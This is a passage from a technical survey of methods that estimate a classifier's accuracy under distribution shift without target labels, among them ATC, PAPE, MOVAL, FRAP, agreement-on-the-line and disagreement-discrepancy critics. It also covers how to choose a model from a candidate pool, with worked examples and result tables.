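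ATC then sets its threshold at a gap of 1 between the two classes' logits. The images below the threshold are those with a misleading shortcut and evidence between 1 and 3, which are also 20% of the misleading images. ATC misses the wrong answers with evidence below 1, but it counts an equal number of right answers, those with evidence between 2 and 3, as wrong. If the shortcut misleads on half of the target images, the true error and the estimate both rise to 10%. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate is correct in a similar setting, no matter how often the shortcut misleads.

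But suppose the evidence is also weaker in the target, between 0 and 2. The network is now wrong on every misleading image, so its accuracy is 50%. Only half of those images, the ones with evidence above 1, fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates 75%. Garg and colleagues also describe this kind of failure.

### The case for plain average confidence

Average confidence had been used mainly as a baseline for evaluating other methods. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, if a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its true accuracy on average and gets closer to it as the number of predictions grows.

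They also derive confidence intervals by assuming that each answer is independently right with a probability equal to the model's confidence. For the ten target images, the expected number of right answers is 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so the estimate of 75% has a standard error of 13 points. With 1,000 images and the same spread of confidences, the standard error would be 1.3 points. The intervals account only for chance, so if the model is overconfident by 20 points, more data will narrow the interval around an estimate that is 20 points too high.

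In experiments on synthetic data under covariate shift, average confidence often estimated accuracy better than difference of confidences and ATC when the model was approximately calibrated, but no method was best in every case. In many cases, the estimation error rose almost in proportion to the calibration error, even for methods that don't assume calibration.

The experiments also address a disagreement in earlier work about temperature scaling on the source data. Guillory and colleagues found that it made average confidence a worse estimate of accuracy, whereas Garg and colleagues found that it improved nearly all estimates. Both results are possible because the quality of the estimates depends on calibration on the target, which a temperature fitted on the source can improve or worsen.

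Kivimäki and colleagues object that researchers usually test these estimators on target sets with thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while someone monitoring a model may need a reliable estimate from a few hundred.

### PAPE: calibrating for the target first

If calibration on the target is what matters, it makes sense to recalibrate for the target before averaging. Białek and colleagues do this for classifiers with two classes in PAPE, short for probabilistic adaptive performance estimation:

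1. Compute an importance weight for each labelled source example.
2. Use the weighted source examples to fit a function that converts the model's score into the probability of the positive class.
3. Apply the function to the model's scores on the target.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate the expected numbers of right and wrong answers of each kind.

Suppose a model flags ten of 100 target patients. PAPE leaves the model's answers unchanged, and its fitted function gives each flagged patient a 0.7 probability of having the disease and each of the others a probability of 0.1. The expected result is seven correct flags, three false alarms, nine missed cases and 81 correct dismissals. The estimated accuracy is 88%, but the model is expected to find only seven of 16 cases, or 44%, which an estimate of accuracy alone would not show.

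Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. They trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and tested them on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table shows the average error over 959 combinations of model and dataset, in units of the standard error of the measured performance on a batch. For a model that is right 80% of the time, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags.

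| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Calibration on the source, unweighted | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting of source results | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Measured accuracy varies by chance from batch to batch, so even someone who knew each model's true accuracy would have an average error of about 0.8. PAPE removes roughly four fifths of the error in estimated accuracy above that level. Ordinary calibration on the source data already removes about two thirds, so the weights add a smaller improvement. PAPE's advantage was larger when performance had changed a lot.

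In the census tests, ATC was barely better than assuming no change, although it had clearly been the best method in the 2022 image tests. The census tests differ in that they use two classes and a modest number of features, the shift is two years of ordinary social change, and ATC used the models' uncalibrated scores. A method's record on corrupted photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on tabular data.

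PAPE assumes covariate shift and overlap between the source and target data. Białek and colleagues state that it will not work if the labels for the same inputs change, or for inputs in regions where the source has no data. In the hospital example, the source has no patients with disagreeing markers, so PAPE has none to weight. Białek and colleagues also expect PAPE to work best with few features, because the weights are harder to estimate when there are many.

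### MOVAL: separate calibration for rare classes

A single correction for all classes can produce misleading estimates when some classes are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 source answers are "benign", with a confidence of 0.95, and ten are "malignant", with a confidence of 0.60. Both kinds are right 90% of the time. The mean confidence is 0.915, so a single correction that matches it to the overall accuracy lowers every confidence by 0.015. This moves the "benign" confidences slightly closer to their accuracy but the "malignant" ones, which were already too low, slightly further away.

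If half of the target answers are "malignant" and both kinds of answer are still right 90% of the time, the corrected confidences average (0.935 + 0.585) / 2 = 0.76, which is 14 points too low. Correcting each class separately gives 0.90 for both, so the estimate is correct.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool based on this idea. MOVAL gives each class its own temperature or threshold, chosen so that the model's estimated performance on that class matches its true performance on labelled source data. It also combines several confidence scores, including one based on how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes.

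The tool can estimate measures other than accuracy, and it works for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. These other measures matter in medicine, where a lesion may cover 1% of a scan. A model that labels every pixel as healthy would be 99% accurate but miss the whole lesion.

Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than 50% in segmentation, compared with earlier methods. These reductions are relative, so the remaining error can still be large. For example, a 43% reduction would lower an error of 20 points to 11.4 points.

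MOVAL is mainly intended for *acquisition shifts*, such as a change of scanner or imaging settings. It takes its corrections from the source data, so it fails if a model becomes less accurate on a class without becoming less confident. For example, it could not detect that the skin-cancer model that relies on ink had become less accurate. Rare classes also provide few examples for fitting the corrections. If a model answers "malignant" ten times and is right nine times, the standard error of the accuracy for that class is more than nine percentage points.

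### FRAP: asking a second model

All the methods so far rely on the confidence of the model under test, which may be wrong after a shift. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add the opinion of a *foundation model*, a general model trained on a very large and varied dataset. They use CLIP, which matches images with text. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

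1. Fit a temperature for CLIP so that its probabilities on the unlabelled target images are as close as possible to those of the tested model.
2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score how well the tested model's probabilities agree with this average.
4. As in ATC, choose a threshold on the score that reproduces the source accuracy, then count the target images above it.

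Suppose the tested model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. If CLIP gives "cat" 0.7, the score is 0.75. If CLIP gives "dog" 0.7 instead, the score falls to 0.61. With a threshold of 0.70, FRAP would count the prediction as right in the first case and wrong in the second, although the tested model is equally confident in both.

The next table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. COTT, an earlier method, uses optimal transport to find the lowest-cost match between the model's target predictions and the source class frequencies, then applies a threshold to the cost.

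| Shift | Average confidence | ATC | COTT | FRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 2.0 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, corrupted | 8.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 22.1 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Average of 18 datasets | 12.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

FRAP does well on the new subgroups, where the earlier methods were weakest, probably because CLIP was trained on many more kinds of animals than the tested networks. It is much worse than average confidence on the digits, and worse than all three alternatives on the corrupted ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues attribute its failures to the limits of the foundation model. Over all 18 datasets, FRAP leads COTT by only 0.2 points.

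Much of the gain over average confidence does not seem to come from CLIP. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error was 8.1 points, slightly below ATC's and far below the 12.3 points of average confidence. The threshold fitted on source data may explain most of this remaining gain. Better calibration of the foundation model also did not always improve the estimates. This is compatible with the exact result for average confidence, which concerns the calibration of the tested model.

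The two image comparisons gave very different results for the older methods. On MNIST, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 14.8 points for average confidence and 2.4 for ATC, whereas the errors in the FRAP tests were 2.0 and 10.3. On CIFAR-10 with natural shifts, ATC's error was 3.0 points in Garg and colleagues' tests and 12.0 in the FRAP tests. The FRAP tests included networks saved at different stages of training, and the networks for MNIST had different designs. An estimator's error in one study is therefore a poor guide to its error on another model, even one trained on the same dataset.

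### What a few target labels are worth

If a model is right on 80% of target inputs, labelling 25 of them at random gives an accuracy estimate with an average error of about 6.4 points, close to FRAP's 6.5. For a model with 50% accuracy, matching FRAP takes about 37 labels. With 100 labels, the average error is between three and four points.

Estimating accuracy from a random labelled sample requires no assumption about the shift, and the error shrinks as the number of labels grows. Estimators that use no labels are most useful when engineers cannot get even a few dozen labels, or when they need a new estimate for every batch. Białek and colleagues considered the second case, with batches of 2,000 predictions. Engineers can then label an occasional sample to check whether the assumptions behind the estimates still hold.

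## What agreement between models reveals about their accuracy

Engineers who have several models for the same task can compare the models' answers without labels. The comparison puts an upper limit on the difference between two models' accuracies, but two models that always agree may both be wrong. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore requires an assumption about how the models make mistakes.

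### Two models differ only where they disagree

Suppose a company compares its old spam filter with a new one on 1,000 messages, and the filters give different answers on 120 of them. On the other 880, both filters are right or both are wrong, so those messages add equally to each filter's total of right answers. The accuracies can therefore differ by at most 120 / 1,000, or 12 percentage points. In general,

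difference in accuracy = (disputed inputs the new model gets right − disputed inputs the old model gets right) / all inputs

Suppose an old and a new filter sort the same 1,000 messages into two classes and disagree on 120. Exactly one filter is right about each disputed message, so if the new filter is right about 75, the old one is right about 45. The new filter's accuracy is therefore higher by 30 / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. With more than two classes, both models can be wrong about a disputed input, but the difference in accuracy is still the difference between the numbers of disputed inputs they get right, divided by the total number of inputs.

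The company can find the exact lead by labelling the 120 disputed messages instead of all 1,000. If it can label only 40 messages, drawing them at random from the disputed ones estimates the lead with a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 5.3 points if it draws them from all 1,000. But even from labelling all 120, the company would learn almost nothing about how accurate either filter is. The new filter's accuracy could be anywhere from 7.5% to 95.5%, depending on how many of the other 880 messages it classified correctly.

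The saving is smaller for some other measures. The F1 score is twice the number of correctly flagged items, divided by the number of positive items plus the number of flagged items. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them positive. A liberal classifier flags three items that a strict one does not, and one of those three is positive. Both classifiers flag three further items, and neither flags the last four. The strict classifier is right about two of the three disputed items, so it leads by 10 points in accuracy. The F1 ranking depends on where the other three positives are:

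| Location of the other three positives | F1, liberal classifier | F1, strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Among the items that neither flags | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the items that both flag | 0.80 | 0.86 |

One experiment compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware, using 500 items for each pair. Finding the more accurate classifier took 55 labels on average, because only the items on which the two disagreed had to be labelled. Finding the one with the higher F1 took 121. An average of 75 labels was enough to pick a classifier whose F1 was certain to be no more than 0.01 below the other's. If both classifiers flag the same number of items, labelling the items on which they disagree is enough to determine which has the higher F1.

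### When disagreement equals error

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, they may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20%. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that when the same network is trained twice, the two copies' disagreement rate is often close to the error rate of each, which would be about 10% in this example.

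In one set of tests, ResNets were each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Copies that saw the same images in a different order had an average error of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2% of test images. Copies with different training images and different starting weights had an error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

The explanation is a form of calibration. Imagine training the network many times and recording the share q of copies that answer "cat" for each photograph. This ensemble is calibrated if, among photographs for which that share is q, a share q are cats. With two classes, cat and dog, the calculation for those photographs is short:

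1. Two random copies disagree if one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. A share q of the photographs are cats, and a random copy gets each of these wrong with probability 1 − q.
3. A share 1 − q are dogs, and a random copy gets each of these wrong with probability q.
4. The error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement.

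In a two-class example, if 80% of a model's copies answer "cat" for each photograph in a group, and 80% of those photographs show cats, two random copies disagree 32% of the time and a random copy is wrong 32% of the time. If only 60% of the photographs show cats, the disagreement is still 32%, but the error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. Jiang and colleagues prove for any number of classes that average disagreement equals average error when the ensemble is calibrated, and that the gap between them is at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over classes.

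The proof covers any target distribution on which the ensemble is calibrated, but shifts often damage calibration. Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, it held approximately under most shifts between these styles, but failed from photographs to cartoons and between photographs and sketches in both directions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if calibration isn't already known, checking it requires labels, which defeats the purpose of the method.

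Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason. They show that the average disagreement is the error that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. The method is therefore similar to using average confidence, which also equals accuracy when a model is calibrated. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes images from ImageNet. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the models are most likely to be wrong. Even so, error rose almost in proportion to disagreement, so disagreement may still help rank sets of inputs by difficulty.

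### Accuracy on the line

Another approach is to study how the accuracies of many models change together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line was usually below the diagonal because the models lost accuracy on the target, but models with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy.

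The axes use the *probit* scale, which converts a proportion into the value that has that proportion of a standard normal distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a straight line in ordinary percentages would reach the upper limit.

For 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of images resembling CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in target accuracy. Neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line. Because the line covers models of widely different accuracy, it doesn't help much in choosing between models with similar accuracy, such as networks that differ only in their random seed.

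Some shifts showed no such pattern. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, the target images come from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

### Fitting the line without target labels

Plotting target accuracies takes target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They plotted each pair of networks as a point, with the pair's agreement on source inputs on one axis and its agreement on target inputs on the other. When accuracies lay on a line, agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. That gives a method for estimating accuracy, which they call ALine-S:

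1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the source and on the unlabelled target.
2. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a straight line.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line.
4. Convert a network's source accuracy to the probit scale, apply the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source inputs and 77% of target inputs, and another pair on 80% and 65%. In probits, these points are (1.28, 0.74) and (0.84, 0.39), so the line through them has a slope of 0.80 and an intercept of −0.29. For a network with 95% source accuracy, or a probit of 1.64, the line gives 0.80 × 1.64 − 0.29 = 1.03, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 85%. A real application would use many more pairs, since any two points lie on a line.

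ALine-S uses a network's own target answers only to help fit the line. A refinement, ALine-D, also uses them to adjust the accuracy estimates. If a pair of networks agrees less on the target than the line predicts, ALine-D lowers the pair's estimated average accuracy. Each pair gives one equation in two unknown accuracies, so three networks, which form three pairs, give three equations in three unknowns. With more networks, ALine-D finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

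The table compares the two lines and gives the mean error, in percentage points, of three estimates of target accuracy. ATC is the thresholding method of Garg and colleagues. "Raw agreement" uses agreement as the accuracy estimate.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², agreement | ALine-D | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
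| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

On the first four shifts, ALine-D was about as accurate as ATC and much better than raw agreement. Its main advantage is the check in step 3. On the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, a user would have known from the scattered agreements that the estimates might be poor. ALine-D still did better than ATC on both datasets, although average confidence did slightly better than either method on the wildlife photographs, with an error of 4.5 points. The check would not have caught the problem with CIFAR-10.2, where the agreements lay very close to a line, but its slope differed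 from that of the accuracies, and the error was nearly four points.

Someone with only one network can measure agreement between copies saved at different stages of its training. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2. The method does not extend to other kinds of model. The accuracies of random forests, for example, fell on the same line as those of neural networks, but the line for their agreement had a different slope or intercept.

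The accuracy and agreement lines have been observed to match on common datasets, but a strong agreement line doesn't prove that accuracies follow it. If every target label in a two-class task were reversed, a network with 85% accuracy would now have 15%. Every agreement would stay the same, so ALine would still return 85%. As in the two-worlds example, the change can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

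### When the best source model is the worst target model

The line can also slope downwards. The skin-cancer network that relies on surgical ink correctly classifies 90% of source lesions but only 50% of those in the clinic. A network that ignores the ink might correctly classify 85% in both places. Networks that rely on the ink to different degrees would fall in between, so those with higher source accuracy would have lower accuracy in the clinic.

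*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports such inverse relationships in several real datasets. Teney and colleagues point out that studies that select models by source performance will miss the best models in these cases, and so fail to notice the pattern. This may make downward lines look rarer than they are.

According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the label can be enough to turn the correlation negative. Shortcut features can have the same effect, because they overshadow the more complex relevant features and leave the model with many irrelevant ones. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on the target error and states how much noise and what kind of irrelevant features make that bound large.

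### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained for a long time on the source data. Many current models are instead only lightly fine-tuned from a large pretrained model. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close to it, so they may still agree with each other after a shift even when they are wrong.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make such copies differ. The copies can start with different random weights in the last layer, train on the data in a different order, or train on different random subsets of it. The table gives the error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score. Copies of CLIP classified corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and copies of two small language models did the other tasks.

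| What differed between copies | Corrupted images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only random starting weights reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the line was too close to the diagonal. The copies agreed almost as much on the target as on the source, so the estimated fall in accuracy was much too small. The correlation in step 3 would not have revealed this problem, because the agreements still lay on a line.

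Combining different base models also worked for language tasks. Fine-tuned models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families lay on a single accuracy line, with a matching agreement line, despite being pretrained on different texts. The largest had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method did not work reliably for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

### How many mistakes models share

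The most serious objection to using agreement as evidence of accuracy is that models trained on similar data make the same mistakes. In an extreme case, all the networks in an ensemble would rely on surgical ink and make the same mistakes because of it.

With two classes, the overlap in mistakes follows from the error rates and the disagreement:

share both get wrong = (sum of the two error rates − disagreement rate) / 2

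If the new spam filter is wrong on 20% of messages and the old one on 23%, and they disagree on 12%, both are wrong on (43 − 12) / 2 = 15.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%, and they would disagree on 34%.

The CIFAR-10 figures of Jiang and colleagues imply a similar overlap in errors. If two networks with an error of about 33.5% made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would disagree on about 55% of images. They actually disagreed on 30% when trained on the same images, and on 35% when trained on different images from different starting weights. Most of the overlap therefore remained when the networks shared no training images. Presumably some images are hard for any network of this design, or for any network that learns from this kind of data.

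Models can agree closely without being accurate. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove this for models that predict numbers. One method they study, stacking, trains many base models and then fits the best weighted combination of their predictions. If two teams each do this with their own k base models, the average squared difference between their combined predictions is at most four times the drop in error that either could expect from using 2k base models. The teams' predictions must therefore be close when doubling the number of base models would barely reduce the error. But doubling may barely help because nearly all the base models are useless. Both teams would then make almost the same poor predictions, and neither could tell from their agreement that the predictions are poor.

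Agreement between language models seems to be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares how models and people read texts. On its scale of excess agreement, pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056 and pairs from 2026 scored 0.178, while pairs of human readers scored 0.040. The models' agreement with readers rose by a similar factor, so shared mistakes do not fully explain the increase. The study does not measure how many errors the models have in common, because there is often no single right way to read a text. It does suggest that the same answer from several recent models is weaker confirmation than the same answer from several independent people.

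### Training a critic to disagree

Since ordinary models may agree too much, one can train a model specifically to disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use such a model, which they call a *critic*, to set an upper limit on the target error. The critic learns to match the tested model's answers on the source and to differ from them as often as possible on the target. Its *disagreement discrepancy* is

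share of target inputs on which they differ − share of source inputs on which they differ

If the critic's answers were the correct labels, this would be exactly the rise in the model's error from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the correct labels, which nobody chose in order to make the model look bad, have a discrepancy no larger than the critic's. Then

target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + allowance for chance

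Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 27% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the limit before the allowance is 35%. At a 1% permitted chance of failure, the allowance adds 3.4 points with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 10.7 points with 1,000 from each.

The idea builds on a bound from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010), which also uses disagreement between classifiers. That bound includes an unknown term, λ, which depends on the target labels. The newer bound replaces λ with an assumption about the critic.

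The approach can give a valid limit on the error even when the network's confidence is misleading. Suppose the skin-cancer network's features record only whether there is ink. A critic that uses these features can classify every lesion as cancerous. It then disagrees with the network on the half of source lesions that have no ink, and on every lesion in the clinic. Its discrepancy is 100% − 50% = 50 points, so the limit on the error is 10% + 50% = 60%. The true error is 50%, whereas an estimate based on the network's confidence of 0.9 would be only 10%.

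However, the limit obtained from the critic can be too low under concept shift. In the earlier two-region example, the photographs stayed the same but some correct labels changed, and the classifier's error rose from 20% to 53%. Since the source and target inputs have the same distribution, any critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on both, so the discrepancy is zero and the limit stays at 20%.

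The limit can also be too low if training fails to find a strong critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds this risk in loss functions that researchers had used to train critics. Training with a poorly chosen loss can underestimate the largest possible discrepancy, so the limit looks more precise but may no longer hold. The paper proposes a new loss to avoid this.

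### A tighter limit where source and target overlap

Some target inputs usually resemble source inputs, so the critic's training objective rewards agreement on source inputs and disagreement on nearly identical target inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this produces critics that disagree more than they need to. ODD, short for overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, trains a second classifier to tell source from target inputs, then gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. This requires another assumption, that within the overlap the model's error is no higher on the target than on the source.

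Mishra and Liu compared the methods on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The error in the table is the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. A result is "safe" if the method did not overestimate accuracy. The critics used either the network's internal features or only its logits. Critics that use only logits are more limited in how they can disagree. "Aligned" networks were trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart.

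| Method | Error, ordinary networks | Safe | Error, aligned networks | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.3 | 20% |
| Critic, features | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 | 100% |
| Critic, logits | 15.3 | 99% | 8.8 | 75% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 | 99% | 16.6 | 93% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 | 93% | 7.4 | 73% |

ATC came closest to the true accuracy of ordinary networks but overestimated it in 71% of tests. The original critic almost never overestimated accuracy when it used the logits, but its limit was about 15 points from the true value. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use may prefer this looser limit because it is rarely too high. A limit based on the features was safer still, but at 28 points from the true accuracy, it is often too loose to be useful.

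Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted the weaker results for aligned networks. A critic with a large discrepancy would help to tell source inputs from target inputs, but alignment removes the features needed to tell them apart. The critic then rarely disagrees with the network, even if the network is often wrong.

ODD reduced the distance for ordinary networks from 15.3 to 11.9 points when it used the logits. Its limit failed in about 7% of those tests, although the permitted chance of failure was 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

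The ink example shows how that can happen. Half of the source lesions have no ink, so a network that detects only ink can't distinguish the clinic's lesions from those. If ODD treats all the clinic's lesions as overlap, it leaves out the critic's disagreement on them and returns a limit of 10%. Its extra assumption is false here because the network is wrong about 10% of the source lesions without ink but 50% of the clinic's lesions.

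## Choosing one model from a pool without target labels

Engineers often have to choose one model to deploy from several usable ones. These may be the same network trained with different settings, or models downloaded from different laboratories. The engineers need to know which model is best on the target data, but not how accurate it is. An estimator that puts every model's accuracy 20 points too high therefore still picks the best one. But an estimator that is off by only two points can pick the wrong one if it overrates one model and underrates another that is three points better.

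The *regret* of a choice is the target accuracy of the best model in the candidate pool minus that of the chosen model.

### A good ranking can still choose badly

Many studies judge a selection rule by how well it orders the whole pool. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models, with d the difference between a model's true rank and its rank under the rule, it is

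rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose six models have target accuracies of 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%, and a rule ranks them correctly except that it swaps the top two. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 12 / 210 = 0.94, but the rule picks the 70% model instead of the 80% one, so the regret is 10 points. If it had swapped the bottom two instead, the correlation would still be 0.94, but the regret would be zero. A rule that ranks the best model first and reverses the other five also has zero regret, with a correlation of −0.14.

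The two measures also give conflicting results in real tests. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) compared methods for choosing among vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One method, Mandoline, reweights labelled source data by user-defined groups. On two collections of photographs, it ranked the models better overall than the paper's own method but put a worse model first.

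### Choosing the best model on source data

*Source validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. It works if the models rank in the same order on the target data, as they do when target accuracy increases linearly with source accuracy. It helps little when an underspecified training procedure produces models with nearly equal source accuracy. It can pick the worst model for the target when a shortcut feature raises source accuracy but lowers target accuracy.

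Label shift can also reverse the accuracy ranking of two models. In the clinic example, the software detects 80% of flu cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. Suppose a rival detects 95% and correctly clears 80%. In January, when half of the patients have flu, the rival is more accurate, at 87.5% compared with 85%. In July, when 10% have flu, the rival's accuracy is 81.5% and the original's is 89%. A clinic that chose the rival in January would have a regret of 7.5 points in July.

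Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, derive the size of the error for two classes:

source accuracy − target accuracy = (p − q) × (detection rate − clearance rate)

Here p and q are the shares of positive cases in the source and the target. Source validation overrates the rival by 6 points (0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06) and underrates the original software by 4 points (0.4 × (−0.10) = −0.04).

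They propose training all the candidates once and keeping them. For each new batch of unlabelled data, they estimate every candidate's accuracy under the label shift assumption and use the one with the highest estimate. They tested this on tabular datasets, drawing 1,000 batches of 100 examples from each, with random class frequencies. Their method averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for source validation over the same candidates. The two methods did about equally well under small shifts, and the advantage of estimation grew with the size of the shift. On some datasets, estimation led to worse choices, and on one about wine quality it lowered accuracy from 42.3% to 34.9%. The batches were built to satisfy the label shift assumption, so the method could do less well on real data.

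### Weighting the source errors

Under covariate shift, engineers can compare models by *importance-weighted validation*, which multiplies each source error by its importance weight. Suppose the earlier classifier is right on 90% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, and a rival is right on 75% of both. The source has two sharp photographs for every blurred one, so the first classifier leads there by 80% to 75%. With the earlier weights of 0.5 for sharp photographs and 2 for blurred ones, the accuracies become 70% and 75%, so engineers would correctly choose the rival.

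*Deep Embedded Validation* (DEV) changes this procedure in two ways. It estimates the weights from the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs, and it reduces the effect of chance variation in the source sample. The second change uses the fact that importance weights should average one. Suppose 300 source photographs happen to include 190 sharp and 110 blurred ones, instead of 200 and 100. The classifier gets 19 and 44 of them wrong, so the weighted error is (0.5 × 19 + 2 × 44) / 300 = 32.5%, although its true target error is 30%. The average weight is 1.05. DEV measures the slope of the weighted errors against the weights, here 0.5, and subtracts 0.5 × (1.05 − 1) = 2.5 points, which gives 30%.

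Both methods require overlap between source and target. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested them on inputs that do not overlap. The benchmark covers neural networks that predict the results of engineering simulations of hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heat sinks. The source and target contain non-overlapping ranges of a main design parameter, so the true importance weight of every source example is zero. The estimated weights can only reflect how the weighting method extrapolates. DEV might still find some overlap in the features, because the training methods in the benchmark make source and target features more alike.

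Setinek and colleagues trained 1,508 networks and compared importance-weighted validation and DEV with source validation and with an oracle that knew the target labels. They looked for the pairing of training method and selection rule that did best on the target in each of 13 combinations of task and network design. The best pairing used source validation in six cases, importance-weighted validation in four and DEV in three. These pairings came close to the oracle. On sheet metal forming, for example, the normalised error was 0.055, compared with 0.053 for the oracle. But finding the best pairing required target labels, so a user who had to choose one rule in advance could expect a larger gap.

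*Reverse validation* uses the source labels without weights. It applies to *unsupervised domain adaptation*, in which a network trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. The steps are:

1. Train a candidate in the usual way and let it label the target inputs.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and train a new network from the target back to the source.
3. Measure the new network's error on the source, where the true labels exist.

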